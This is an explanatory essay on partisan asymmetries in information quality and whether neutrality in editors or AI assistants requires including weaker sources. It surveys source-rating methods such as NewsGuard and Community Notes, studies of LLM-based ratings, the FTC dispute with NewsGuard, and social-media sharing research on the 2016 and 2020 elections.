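# Political differences in information quality, and what neutrality costs when sources are unequal

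## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

Political neutrality, for an editor, an encyclopedia or the maker of an AI assistant, means not favouring one political viewpoint over another. Reliability means passing on accurate information. The two aims are usually compatible, but they may conflict if one political side's information is, on the whole, less accurate than the other's. Many researchers have asked whether this is so, mostly about the United States. A difference of this kind is called a partisan asymmetry, meaning that one side shares, sees or believes more false material than the other. Researchers who report one in the United States usually say that the right has the less accurate information.

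Suppose an editor or an AI assistant has to write a neutral summary of the dispute over whether a state should end voting by post. A search finds ten articles for ending it and ten for keeping it. Eight of the articles on one side come from outlets with poor ratings for accuracy, compared with two on the other. (The numbers are invented, and it doesn't matter yet which side is which.) If the summary gives each side equal space and uses the articles without regard to these ratings, most of one half will rest on poorly rated outlets.

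The general argument behind the example runs like this:

1. The quality of information differs by political side.
2. Neutrality requires representing the sides equally.
3. So neutrality requires including worse information.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) make this argument in a few sentences of *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They write about large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and their main thesis is instead that developers cannot reach full neutrality but can approximate it with eight techniques, which they describe. They also ask whether neutrality would even be desirable, and data quality is the last reason they give for doubt. It "might differ by political viewpoints", so neutrality "may require incorporating lower-quality information", including misinformation, which could make a system less reliable. They hedge each of these claims. When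 they return to the reasons against neutrality near the end of the paper, they mention people's preferences, companies' free speech rights and effects on the information environment, but not data quality.

Fisher and colleagues cite three works for the premise about quality. Two are empirical papers, *Less Than You Think* by Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019) and *Differences in Misinformation Sharing Can Lead to Politically Asymmetric Sanctions* by Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024). The third is a discussion piece in ICLR Blogposts, *LLMs' Potential Influences on Our Democracy* by Potter, Choi and colleagues (2025), and three of its four authors also signed the paper by Fisher and colleagues. The piece relies on Mosleh and colleagues for who shares accurate content, so the only empirical support among the three citations comes from the two papers. Potter and colleagues add a clear statement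 of the choice, which is whether a language model should represent the scientific consensus that humans are changing the climate or present the arguments for and against equally in the name of balance.

Philosophers had discussed this problem earlier, in science journalism. Gerken (2019), in *How to balance Balanced Reporting and Reliable Reporting*, describes one ideal on which reporters should present opposing hypotheses without favouring any of them, and another on which they should report the most reliably based hypotheses and avoid those without a reliable basis. The ideals conflict when reporters include unreliable sources for balance that they could have avoided, or exclude people for the sake of reliability. Gerken grants that excluding minority voices from debates that bear on their own welfare can look authoritarian. In science journalism, the conflict arises story by story, and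 the weaker source might be on either side. If one political side's sources were generally less reliable, the harm from keeping balance, or from dropping it, would tend to run in the same political direction each time.

### Misinformation, low-quality sources and false balance

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the person who shares it. Not every researcher would accept this definition. *A survey of expert views on misinformation* (Altay et al., 2023) offered 150 academics a choice of definitions. The most popular was "false and misleading information", followed by the same phrase with "spread unintentionally" added. The National Academies report *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) makes a practical case for leaving intent out, because intent belongs to the person who shares a claim, not to the claim, and is very hard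 to establish once many people have shared a post.

For scientific topics, the committee defines misinformation as information that asserts or implies claims "inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time". The phrase "at the time" means that a claim's status can change. The consensus on how COVID-19 spreads moved from surfaces to the air, so the same sentence could count as misinformation in one month and as sound advice some months later.

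"Misleading" is harder to define than "false". The Washington Post once ran the headline "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of COVID deaths". It was true, because by then the great majority of the most vulnerable people had been vaccinated. Opponents of vaccination shared it as a sign that the vaccines did not work, and the committee counts this implication as misinformation. Researchers disagree about such cases. A feature for the journal Science, Pulitzer Center's *A Field's Dilemmas* (2024), describes a Chicago Tribune headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The story under it was factual. The American Psychological Association treats the article as a prime example of misinformation, while the political scientist Brendan Nyhan doesn't think it useful to call it that. Whether a study counts such headlines changes what it measures, and could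 change the size of the asymmetry it finds.

Most studies use source ratings, which are scores for whole outlets or web domains, rather than judging headlines one at a time, because there are far fewer outlets than articles. A low-quality source is an outlet that a stated set of raters scores poorly for accuracy or editorial practice. The score is only a rough guide to the accuracy of any one story, since poorly rated and well-rated outlets both publish true and false stories. ScienceUpFirst's *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, a summary of advice on one widely used set of ratings, cautions researchers against assuming that everything on an "untrustworthy" site is inaccurate. Whether the raters themselves lean to one side is a separate dispute.

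False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* (Terzian, 2025) opens with an example from the summer of 2018, when BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, to debate "Is climate change real?" with Philip Foster, who denied it. About 97% of scientists agreed at the time that climate change was real. Read refused, and the station went ahead with a replacement. Terzian's concern is that a listener who cannot check the climate data has only the disagreement to go on, and may reasonably conclude from it that the question is open.

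False balance can occur without a low-quality source. A programme that gives equal time to a mainstream climate scientist and a well-qualified outlier can still mislead its audience about where expert opinion stands. An article can also quote a poor source without creating false balance if it makes clear how weak the evidence is.

### Three meanings of neutrality

Fisher and colleagues define neutrality as being impartial, which leaves open what an impartial summariser would do with those twenty articles. The premise that neutrality requires representing the sides equally goes beyond that definition, but it is easy to accept without examination because it sounds like a definition itself.

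Under equal-space neutrality, each political side gets the same amount of room, whatever the quality of its sources. This is an old newsroom rule. Gerken and Terzian both quote a 1989 definition under which reporters give the conflicting sides "roughly equal attention". Even newsrooms that use the rule have doubts about it. Gerken points out that the BBC's guidelines required "due impartiality" on controversial subjects but also allowed staff to give minority views less weight than the prevailing consensus. In the postal voting summary, equal space would give each side half the words.

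Equal-standard neutrality applies one quality test to all sources and accepts whatever political mix results. If the test is the outlet's rating, the editor drops ten of the twenty articles and keeps two from one side and eight from the other. That split is lopsided, but a test applied equally to both sides isn't biased merely because one side does worse on it. That side's best reply is that the other side wrote the test, which is why the raters matter so much. Gerken's ideal of reliable reporting comes close to equal-standard neutrality, though Gerken contrasts it with balance and does not call it a kind of neutrality. Anyone who counts this standard as neutrality has no reason to accept that neutrality requires equal representation.

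Equal-approval neutrality means choosing the answer that people on opposing sides approve of about equally, and as highly as possible. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose it in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They ask people where they stand on an issue, show them an AI system's answer, and turn their ratings into an average approval score for each side, s₁ and s₂, between 0 and 1. They then set aside any answer if another one scores higher with one side and no lower with the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier, and the neutral answer is the one on it with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|.

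Both parts of the rule affect which answer is chosen. Suppose the two sides score three answers at 0.30 and 0.30, 0.65 and 0.70, and 0.80 and 0.45. The first has no gap, but it is eliminated because both sides prefer the second. (A flat refusal to answer might score like the first.) Of the remaining two, the second is chosen because its gap is much smaller, 0.05 compared with 0.35.

This procedure doesn't fix how many words each side gets. One could stretch "representing the sides equally" to cover equal approval, but then it no longer follows that the information will be worse, because that depends on what people approve of. If one side trusts outlets with poor ratings, it may mark down an answer that ignores what those outlets report. Stray and colleagues expect the opposite effect. They hypothesize that people will object to misleading arguments from the opposing side and that this will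 make answers more accurate, though they accept that approval is not the same as truth.

So the premise holds only under equal-space neutrality. Many people mean equal space when they ask for neutrality, so the argument still matters. But it applies only to that rule, and someone who prefers another can accept all its claims about partisan asymmetry and stay neutral.

### Factual, value and mixed questions

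Giving each side equal space does more harm on some questions than on others. Whether the climate is warming is a factual question, which evidence can settle. Whether carbon should be taxed is at least partly a value question, because two people could agree on every fact about emissions and prices and still disagree if one cares more about present costs and the other about future harm. Stray and colleagues use nearly the same examples to explain why their study keeps to policy questions. Health Journalism Glossary's *False balance (false equivalence)* makes a similar distinction for reporters. A story should have room for perspectives that science cannot show to be true or untrue, but bringing in an outlying voice to contradict a settled fact, just for the sake of balance, is false balance.

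Most political disputes mix questions of fact and value. A dispute over postal voting, for example, may involve both how often officials count ineligible ballots, which is a factual question, and how much risk of fraud is worth accepting so that more people can vote easily, which is a value question. Giving equal space to the two answers to the value question doesn't reduce accuracy, but giving equal space to two claims about the number of ineligible ballots may reduce it considerably if one of them is wrong. The natural remedy is to separate the questions and treat them differently.

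Separating disputes about facts from disputes about values can be hard. The National Academies committee describes the long argument over whether breast cancer screening should start at 40 or at 50. The data support either age, yet each camp has published papers accusing the other of spreading misinformation or of recommending something unethical. People who favour 40 give priority to finding cases and accept more false alarms, while people who favour 50 accept missing some cases to limit overdiagnosis and save scarce resources. Similarly, Britain's National Health Service recommends electronic cigarettes to people who want to stop smoking, and that advice can look like inaccurate science where the policy goal is different. A researcher who classifies such disagreements as misinformation will mistake a difference in values for an asymmetry in information quality.

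Stray and colleagues go further. They suspect that most factual disputes are really about sources and interpretation, and note that people hold different values about which sources and methods to believe. That seems to fit the screening debate well, but it fits the dispute over whether the climate is warming much less well. People can disagree about whom to trust even when the evidence is not evenly divided.

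### Viewpoints and the sources that carry them

Another gap in the argument is that ratings and sharing records describe outlets, domains and posts, whereas neutrality applies to viewpoints. An outlet with a poor record on accuracy can voice a reasonable view, such as that voting in person is a civic ritual worth keeping, and that record is no evidence against the view.

In the example of the twenty articles, eight of the ten on one side come from low-quality sources, but two do not. If those two make the case properly, the editor can write that side's half of the summary from them alone, which keeps the space equal and leaves out low-quality sources. We can infer little about the best article on each side from the average difference in quality between the sides. So even under equal-space neutrality, the conclusion depends on the further assumption that good sources for one side's view are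 unavailable.

Sometimes the assumption is true. If the view is a factual claim that the evidence contradicts, well-rated outlets will mostly not endorse it, and looking harder won't help. A system that takes in text in bulk, without choosing individual articles, may also end up with something closer to the average article than to the best ones. Substituting the two good articles for the other eight is also risky, because they may argue for a milder position, which people on that side may not recognise as theirs.

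### What kind of evidence would help

Whether information quality differs by political side is an empirical question, and three kinds of research bear on it: studies of source ratings and their reliability, records of what people post and see, and surveys and experiments on what people believe. Their results can differ because people share some stories they don't believe and keep some they do believe to themselves. If one side shares false stories at a higher rate, its members may be more willing to pass on a given false story, or more false stories aimed at them may be in circulation. Pulitzer Center's feature leaves both possibilities open. The supply of false stories probably matters more for an editor or an AI assistant, since both draw on what others have published.

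Records of what people share can't show whether neutrality requires equal representation, because that depends on what neutrality is for, and people can reasonably disagree about its purpose. Experiments can still help people choose by measuring how balanced and unbalanced presentations affect audiences' beliefs and trust. The most direct evidence on the conclusion that neutrality lets in worse information would come from auditing the sources that encyclopedias, search engines and AI assistants actually use, and from comparing the accuracy of their answers under different rules.

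## How source quality is rated, and whether the raters are biased

If the people who rate sources favour one political side, some or even all of the partisan asymmetry that studies find could result from their bias. How plausible that is depends on how an outlet gets its score and how much the process leaves to the rater's judgment.

### How an outlet gets its score

NewsGuard, a New York company founded in 2018, sells reliability ratings of news outlets to advertisers and individual subscribers, and many researchers use them too. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine criteria, with points that add up to 100:

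| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| No significant level of false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Responsible gathering and presentation of information | 18 |
| Effective correction of errors | 12.5 |
| Responsible handling of news and opinion | 12.5 |
| No deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Disclosure of ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clear labels on advertising | 7.5 |
| Names of those in charge, with any conflicts of interest | 5 |
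| Names of content creators, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

Each criterion is pass-fail, so a site gets all the points for it or none. Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues (2026) point out in *Friends as Sensors* that only certain total scores are therefore possible. A site also gets the points for any criterion that doesn't apply to it, so a site with no advertising still gets the points for labeling ads.

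A NewsGuard analyst with journalistic training examines the site and drafts an explanation of each decision. If the site seems likely to fail a criterion, the analyst tries to contact its owner and includes any reply. At least one senior editor and the company's two chief executives then review the draft before NewsGuard publishes it. A site that fails only on corrections and on the handling of opinion scores 75, the lowest score that NewsGuard labels "Generally Credible". NewsGuard calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60.

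The total mixes accuracy with openness, so it is not a percentage of true stories, and an outlet that publishes false content can outscore an accurate one. An outlet that publishes enough false content to fail the 22-point criterion may lose 40 points, because NewsGuard gives that failure as one reason to fail a site on responsible reporting as well. If it passes everything else, it still scores 60 and counts as "Credible with Exceptions". An outlet with accurate stories, sound sourcing and honest headlines that fails the other six criteria would score 50, in the unreliable range. There may be few real outlets like either of these.

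Some of the criteria leave little room for political bias. Anyone can check whether a site names its owner, and NewsGuard reasonably points out that there is no liberal or conservative way to have a process for posting corrections. But the corrections criterion is worth 12.5 points, while the two largest criteria are worth 40 together and require someone to decide what counts as "egregiously misleading" and how much of it is significant. A site can also fail the criterion on handling opinion if it selects stories one-sidedly without disclosing its perspective, and judging this requires some idea of what a fair selection would look like. If NewsGuard's analysts do lean one way, it would most likely affect these judgments.

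Media Bias/Fact Check, a US website, rates sources for political lean and accuracy. It has reviewed 10,808 sources, according to its *About This Data*, and places them on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Staff set this score by comparing an outlet's editorial positions with written definitions of the left and right positions in 16 policy areas, such as abortion, taxes and voter ID (Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues, 2025, *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*). The site also grades each outlet's factual reporting from "very high" to "low".

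In the ratings described in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026), an outlet's overall credibility depends mainly on factuality and bias. A strongly partisan outlet can therefore be rated less credible even if its facts are right. This penalty treats the two sides equally only if the raters have placed the political centre correctly. The factuality grade is a better measure for comparing the two sides' accuracy.

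Panels of professional fact-checkers use a simpler method. A researcher asks each panel member how much they trust each outlet on a list, then averages the answers. This is quick, but it produces no written reasons that an outlet could dispute if it objects to its score.

### Whether agreement between raters rules out bias

These methods differ considerably but produce similar rankings. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* and found that they generally correlated highly. They then estimated the missing ratings and used principal component analysis to combine the sets into a single score for 11,520 domains. This technique finds the dimension along which the sets vary most together. Researchers should therefore usually get similar results whichever set they use.

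This agreement makes careless or eccentric rating an unlikely explanation for the asymmetry, but a bias that the raters share could still explain it. If two raters who otherwise agreed each took 20 points off every right-leaning outlet, their scores would still match. A shared bias is plausible because journalists, fact-checkers and academics have similar educations and social circles.

Conservative critics think they have found bias in NewsGuard's ratings. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, averaged the NewsGuard scores of a list of outlets that the company AllSides had classified by political lean. The left and lean-left outlets averaged 91 and the right and lean-right outlets 66, according to the Washington Examiner's *Media ‘watchdog’ grades with heavy left-wing bias*. Biased raters would produce a gap like this, but so would fair raters if the right-leaning outlets on the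 list really were lower in quality. We can't tell from the averages which happened.

NewsGuard's usual reply has a similar weakness. *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026) lists pairs in which the conservative outlet scores higher: Fox News over MSNBC, the Washington Examiner over the Daily Beast, the Daily Caller over the Daily Kos. These pairs refute the claim that NewsGuard always favours the left. But NewsGuard chose the pairs, and a rater who was too hard on one side on average could still score some of that side's outlets above their rivals.

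Jula Lühring, Jana Lasser and colleagues studied NewsGuard's ratings more systematically, in nine countries, and found no bias against conservative outlets. Average scores were 77 in Germany and Austria and 57 in the United States, according to *NewsGuard*, a summary by the Complexity Science Hub, which was involved in the study. The US scores were especially low among right-leaning outlets. ScienceBlog reports the researchers' explanation that small and very partisan sites tend to lack editorial practices. This is plausible, and an outsider can check much of it, but it relies on NewsGuard's own pass and fail decisions. A stronger test would use raters who don't share NewsGuard's suspected political lean.

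### Politically balanced panels

Pennycook and Rand (2019) ran such a test in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*. They surveyed 1,010 Americans in one study and 970 in another, asking how familiar they were with 60 news sites and how much they trusted each. Twenty of the sites were mainstream outlets, twenty were "hyperpartisan" sites with very slanted coverage, and twenty had published blatantly false stories. To make the panel politically balanced, Pennycook and Rand gave Democrats' and Republicans' ratings equal weight, however many of each took part.

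Republicans trusted mainstream outlets much less than Democrats did, but still more than they trusted hyperpartisan or false-news sites. In the balanced ratings, every mainstream outlet but one scored above every hyperpartisan and false-news site. Pennycook and Rand also asked eight professional fact-checkers to rate the same sites. The correlation between the fact-checkers' ratings and the balanced panel's was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match.

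This is better evidence against the charge of bias than any comparison between experts, because half the weight came from Republicans. But the sites came from three very different groups, and telling a national newspaper from a hoax site is much easier than ranking two middling outlets. The panel also distrusted sites its members had never heard of. When Pennycook and Rand dropped the ratings of people unfamiliar with a site, the panel did much worse at separating good sources from bad ones. Distrusting unfamiliar sites helps when most of the obscure sites on the list are bad, but it would also count against a careful new local paper.

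### The bridging algorithm in Community Notes

Another remedy is a bridging algorithm, which doesn't require raters to state their party. It infers from people's past ratings who tends to disagree with whom, and rewards judgments that they share. X, formerly Twitter, uses one for Community Notes, the short corrections that users attach to other people's posts. Users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). One could score outlets in the same way.

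Wojcik and colleagues (2022) published the formula in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's first name:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

r̂ᵤₙ is the predicted rating that user *u* gives note *n*. μ is the general level of ratings, and iᵤ is higher for users who rate generously. fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm estimates from the pattern of ratings. When the two positions have the same sign, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating, so this term accounts for the approval a note gets from people who share its viewpoint. iₙ is the note's helpfulness after the other terms are accounted for, and X shows a note publicly if iₙ reaches about 0.40.

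To estimate all these values, the algorithm minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values:

Σ (rᵤₙ − r̂ᵤₙ)² + λᵢ (μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + λ_f (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The sum runs over all the ratings, and rᵤₙ is the rating the user gave. In the published version, λᵢ is 0.15 and λ_f is 0.03. Because the penalty on the i terms is five times heavier, the algorithm attributes a note's popularity to the note's own helpfulness only to the extent that shared viewpoint can't explain it.

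Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of −0.5 and 20 have a viewpoint of +0.5, all are equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and μ is 0.2. Everyone in the larger group rates note A as helpful and everyone in the smaller group rates it as unhelpful, so its average is 0.8. Note B averages 0.7 in both groups. Ignoring the penalty, the values that fit note A are iₙ = 0.3 and fₙ = −1, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger group and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller one. The values that fit note B are iₙ = 0.5 and fₙ = 0. So X would show note B but not note A, although note A has the higher average.

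The algorithm's weakness is that it uses only the ratings, so it can't distinguish people who doubt a note from people who resent it. Suppose the 20 raters dislike note B because it helps their opponents, and their average rating for it drops to 0.3. Then iₙ is 0.3 and the note stays hidden, though it is as accurate as before.

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in simulations that the algorithm is highly sensitive to raters' biases and suppresses many helpful notes, and that a hostile minority of 5–20% of raters could block the notes it targeted. Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, cite records of real ratings in which people tended to rate notes from their own side as more helpful. They also report that over four years only 13.55%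 of posts with a proposed note ended up displaying one, after an average wait of 26 hours.

In their own experiment, Juncosa and colleagues asked 432 people to write notes alone and then revise them in pairs. Experts scored the notes from 0 to 10. Working together raised the score by an average of 0.76 points when partners didn't know each other's party and 0.16 when they did. Mixed pairs also improved notes on Republican posts more than pairs of Republicans did, but on Democratic posts the make-up of the pair made no clear difference. A balanced panel might therefore work better if its members don't know each other's politics.

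Balanced panels and bridging algorithms make it harder for one side to impose its judgment. But they measure what the two sides can agree to trust, so a true claim that one side hates may score badly.

### Ratings made by language models

Language models can rate thousands of outlets cheaply, and an AI assistant that searches the web has to judge quality in some way whenever it picks a source. In Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer's first study of how well models do this, ChatGPT's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.54 with those of human experts, as Mujahid and colleagues report. A rank correlation is 1 if both put the outlets in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. In a later audit of nine models, Yang and Menczer found an average correlation of 0.50 with experts but 0.79 between the models, according to Eldifrawi and colleagues. The larger models more often declined to rate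 little-known outlets, and the smaller ones made more mistakes.

The models thus agree with each other much more than with the experts, so averaging several of them won't remove any errors they share. Yang and Menczer found that the models shared a tendency to give left-leaning sites higher credibility ratings, which Eldifrawi and colleagues attribute to a left lean in the training text. Telling a model to answer as a supporter of one party also shifted its ratings towards outlets on that side. The outlets hadn't changed, so the ratings must depend partly on something other than the outlets' records. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

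A model's ratings also depend on how it is asked. Mujahid and colleagues gave several older models only an outlet's name and compared the answers with Media Bias/Fact Check's three grades for factual reporting. The best model matched 56.5% of the grades, slightly below the 57.1% from calling every outlet "high". When they asked a model 18 specific questions about each outlet and trained a simple classifier on the answers, the figure rose to 80.6%. The errors favoured popular outlets and American ones.

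Eldifrawi and colleagues hid outlets' names to keep reputation out of the assessment. They collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites and had a language model judge each article's accuracy by comparing it with evidence from a web search. They then trained a program to predict Media Bias/Fact Check's five-level factuality grade from these judgments. With more weight on recent articles, the program predicted the correct grade for 95% of the sites. This is some reason to think that the grades reflect what outlets publish, and not just what raters have heard about them. The result doesn't rule out political bias among the human raters, because the program learned from their grades and could have learned any bias in them.

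### The objection that researchers label what they dislike

Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024), in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that researchers who study how people respond to false claims lack a reliable way of telling which claims are false. Researchers either decide for themselves or rely on fact-checkers and rating companies, who often disagree and may share biases even when they agree. "Misinformation" can then mean whatever researchers find objectionable. If so, a finding that conservatives believe more misinformation might show only that they believe more claims that researchers dislike.

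Uscinski and colleagues do not deny that claims can be true or false. They recommend that researchers define their terms, check how well the ratings they borrow perform, avoid generalising from a few claims, and test beliefs about a wider range of scientific consensuses, including ones that researchers might reject. They also suggest more modest labels. A researcher could write that a story came from outlets that rating agencies disfavour, without implying that it was false.

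Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024), in *Misinformed about misinformation*, reply to this kind of criticism, though they don't name Uscinski and colleagues. They concede that researchers should state what they count as misleading and why, and be open about their own concerns. But they argue that having opinions doesn't automatically make someone biased, and that researchers can still study misinformation if they are specific about the claims and the community. They also show how much the definition matters. Studies that count only false claims from unreliable sites find that the average user sees very little misinformation, while studies that include hyperpartisan material from mainstream outlets find a much larger problem.

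Parts of the critique seem overstated. People often believe plainly false things because they haven't seen the evidence or don't trust whoever presented it, which counts against the claim by Uscinski and colleagues that nobody would believe something unambiguously false. The balanced panels also weaken part of the objection, at least for outlets. If Republicans, too, trust hoax sites less than national newspapers, the low ratings can't come only from the tastes of liberal academics.

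The objection about bias is stronger against studies of individual claims, where a researcher picks ten or twenty statements and may think of one side's errors more easily. Researchers can avoid it by writing "low-rated" instead of "false", but the argument that neutrality lets in worse information holds only if the low-rated material really is worse.

### What outlet scores miss

Even a fair score for an outlet can mislead about a particular article. The Washington Post headline about vaccinated people and COVID deaths was true and came from a highly rated newspaper, but Goel, Green and colleagues (2023) found that Twitter users with a history of sharing false anti-vaccine stories shared the article disproportionately. In *Mainstream News Articles Co-Shared with Fake News Buttress Misinformation Narratives*, they identified other articles from reliable outlets that were unusually popular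 with people who also shared false news. These articles contained storylines typical of false news significantly more often than the same outlets' other articles did, even after the researchers accounted for people choosing articles that suited their politics.

Such articles may do more harm than outright falsehoods. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) measured in experiments how vaccine stories affected people's willingness to get vaccinated, then combined the results with the number of views each story got on Facebook in early 2021. They estimated that sceptical stories fact-checkers had not flagged reduced that willingness 46 times as much as flagged stories, mostly because more people saw them. The Chicago Tribune's story about the doctor who died after a vaccination was among the most widely viewed.

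A filter based on outlet scores would have let both newspapers' stories through. Studies that use such scores would count them as high-quality news, whatever the people sharing them meant to suggest. This could distort a comparison between the sides. If one side misleads mainly with false stories from poor outlets, and the other mainly with true stories from good ones, outlet scores will register only the first. We can't learn from the scores how often either happens.

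An outlet's score can also underrate a sound story, because some outlets lose points for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. NewsGuard concedes that a highly professional site will get 95 instead of 100 if it withholds its reporters' names because they are in danger. Today's score may also be wrong for an article from five years ago, since NewsGuard says more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts. An editor with twenty articles on postal voting can reasonably use the ratings to decide which to check first, but still needs to read them.

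### The dispute over NewsGuard

The argument over NewsGuard's fairness has become a legal fight with the US government. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. The next month he said it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets a free pass. Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission called NewsGuard part of a "censorship cartel". President Trump then made Ferguson and Carr the chairmen of their agencies.

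On May 20, 2025 the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over records going back to 2018, including records of its methods, its customers' identities and documents about its ratings. In September the FTC approved a merger between the advertising companies Omnicom and Interpublic, on conditions that effectively stop the merged company from using NewsGuard. According to NewsGuard's petition, the FTC had revised those conditions after Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low NewsGuard score, complained that the draft didn't cover NewsGuard.

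In January 2026 NewsGuard asked the FTC to withdraw its demand, and in February it sued. It argues that the agency is punishing it for its journalism, and that its ratings don't disfavour conservatives. Its critics also include the left-wing site Consortium News, which sued it for defamation and lost. NewsGuard also argues that the First Amendment would protect its ratings even if they were biased. Its complaint (NewsGuard (2026)) quotes a Supreme Court opinion that the government may not decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression".

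The FTC rejected the request in March. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson wrote that the agency was investigating whether advertisers and agencies had illegally agreed to withhold advertising by using shared lists of unsuitable publishers. He added that the FTC had sent similar demands to many other organisations, and that NewsGuard had not shown that the demand had changed anything it published. He wrote that his own earlier statements about NewsGuard merely reflected his enforcement priorities.

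In April the FTC settled with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, Publicis and WPP, which did not admit wrongdoing, UPI reported. The FTC's *WPP Order* (2026) covers ad placement decisions based on the "veracity of news reporting", on labels such as "misinformation", or on journalistic standards set by a third party, with an exception for fraudulent content. The companies may still apply such standards if an advertiser explicitly asks them to, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The FTC later proposed a similar order for another agency, Havas.

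The day after the April settlement, the FTC dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records, saying it no longer needed them. NewsGuard replied that the settlement made things worse by shutting the company out of more of the advertising market. A federal judge, Dabney Friedrich, refused to block the FTC's measures for the time being, ruling that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, arguing that the FTC was restricting its speech by imposing a financial burden (MLex, *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe*, 2026). In October the appeals judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the FTC had caused (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). No ruling had been reported by early December.

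The same appeals court had earlier voted two to one to leave in place, for the time being, an order blocking a similar demand to Media Matters, a liberal group, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation.

None of these decisions settles whether the ratings are biased. The FTC's case is about collusion between advertising companies, which would be illegal even if every rating were accurate, and NewsGuard's case is about free speech, which covers inaccurate ratings too. But the orders do affect equal-standard neutrality, because an advertising company can no longer apply one test of accuracy to every outlet by default. The FTC regards such a test as a possible way of favouring one side.

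## Records of what people post and see

Once outlets have ratings, a researcher can collect people's posts and count how many of the links lead to low-rated outlets. Unlike surveys, this method doesn't rely on people to remember or admit what they posted, which is a big advantage. But a link doesn't show whether the person who posted it believed the story, or whether the story was false. Nearly all of this research uses data from Facebook or Twitter (now X).

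### The 2016 and 2020 elections

Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched Twitter accounts to voter registration records to build a panel of 16,442 voters who were active between August and early December 2016. They counted an outlet as fake news if it looked like a news site but lacked the editorial procedures that keep news accurate. Among people who shared anything political, fewer than 5% on the left or in the centre shared a link to such an outlet, compared with 11% on the right and 21% on the extreme right.

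About 0.1% of the panel, or 16 accounts according to Inquirer's *On Twitter, tiny fraction of users spreading the most fake info*, sent 79.8% of the links to fake news outlets. The median account in this group tweeted 71 times a day, and Grinberg and colleagues suspect that many of them were partly automated. They excluded the most extreme accounts when they compared left and right, so the gap between the sides doesn't depend on those accounts. Only a minority on each side shared fake news links, and even on the extreme right, 79% of those who posted about politics never did.

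Grinberg and colleagues also estimated how likely people were to share a link once it had appeared in their feed. When the source matched their politics, liberals and conservatives shared at similar rates, and whether the source was fake made no significant difference. Their feeds differed much more. Fake news outlets supplied at least 5% of the political links in the feeds of 16.3% of people on the right, but only 2.5% of people on the left had feeds with that much fake news. People choose whom to follow, so the feeds partly reflect their own choices.

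The pattern on Facebook was similar that year. *Less than you think* (Guess, Nagler and Tucker, 2019) linked a survey to respondents' actual sharing. Over 90% of the sample shared no links to fake news sites, according to the NYU Center for Data Science. The researchers report in their summary that conservatives and older people were more likely to share such links. Reason (2019) noted that the fake news sites of 2016 were largely pro-Trump, so conservatives may have been no more gullible than anyone else and simply had more propaganda aimed at them.

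Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues studied data from the 2020 election on 208 million US Facebook users. In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), they compared the political news people could have seen, the news Facebook's ranking showed them, and the news they engaged with. The liberal and conservative audiences became more separate at each step. AllSides (2023) reported that 97% of the political news pages that Meta's outside fact-checkers rated false had more conservative than liberal viewers.

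A page counts towards that figure even if its audience was only slightly more conservative than liberal, so the figure doesn't mean that conservatives accounted for 97% of the views. It also depends on which stories the fact-checkers chose to examine. David Lazer, who helped lead the research, told Northeastern Global News that pages and groups did more than ordinary users to keep the audiences apart (*Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*).

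### Suspensions on Twitter after the 2020 election

In all this research, journalists, academics or fact-checkers decided which outlets or stories were bad, so a shared bias could explain the results. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to address this problem in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*. They randomly selected 9,000 users from 100,000 who had posted election hashtags on Twitter in October 2020. Half of the 9,000 had used #Trump2020 and half had used #VoteBidenHarris2020. They recorded the news links each user shared in the month before the election, then checked the accounts again in July 2021. By then Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

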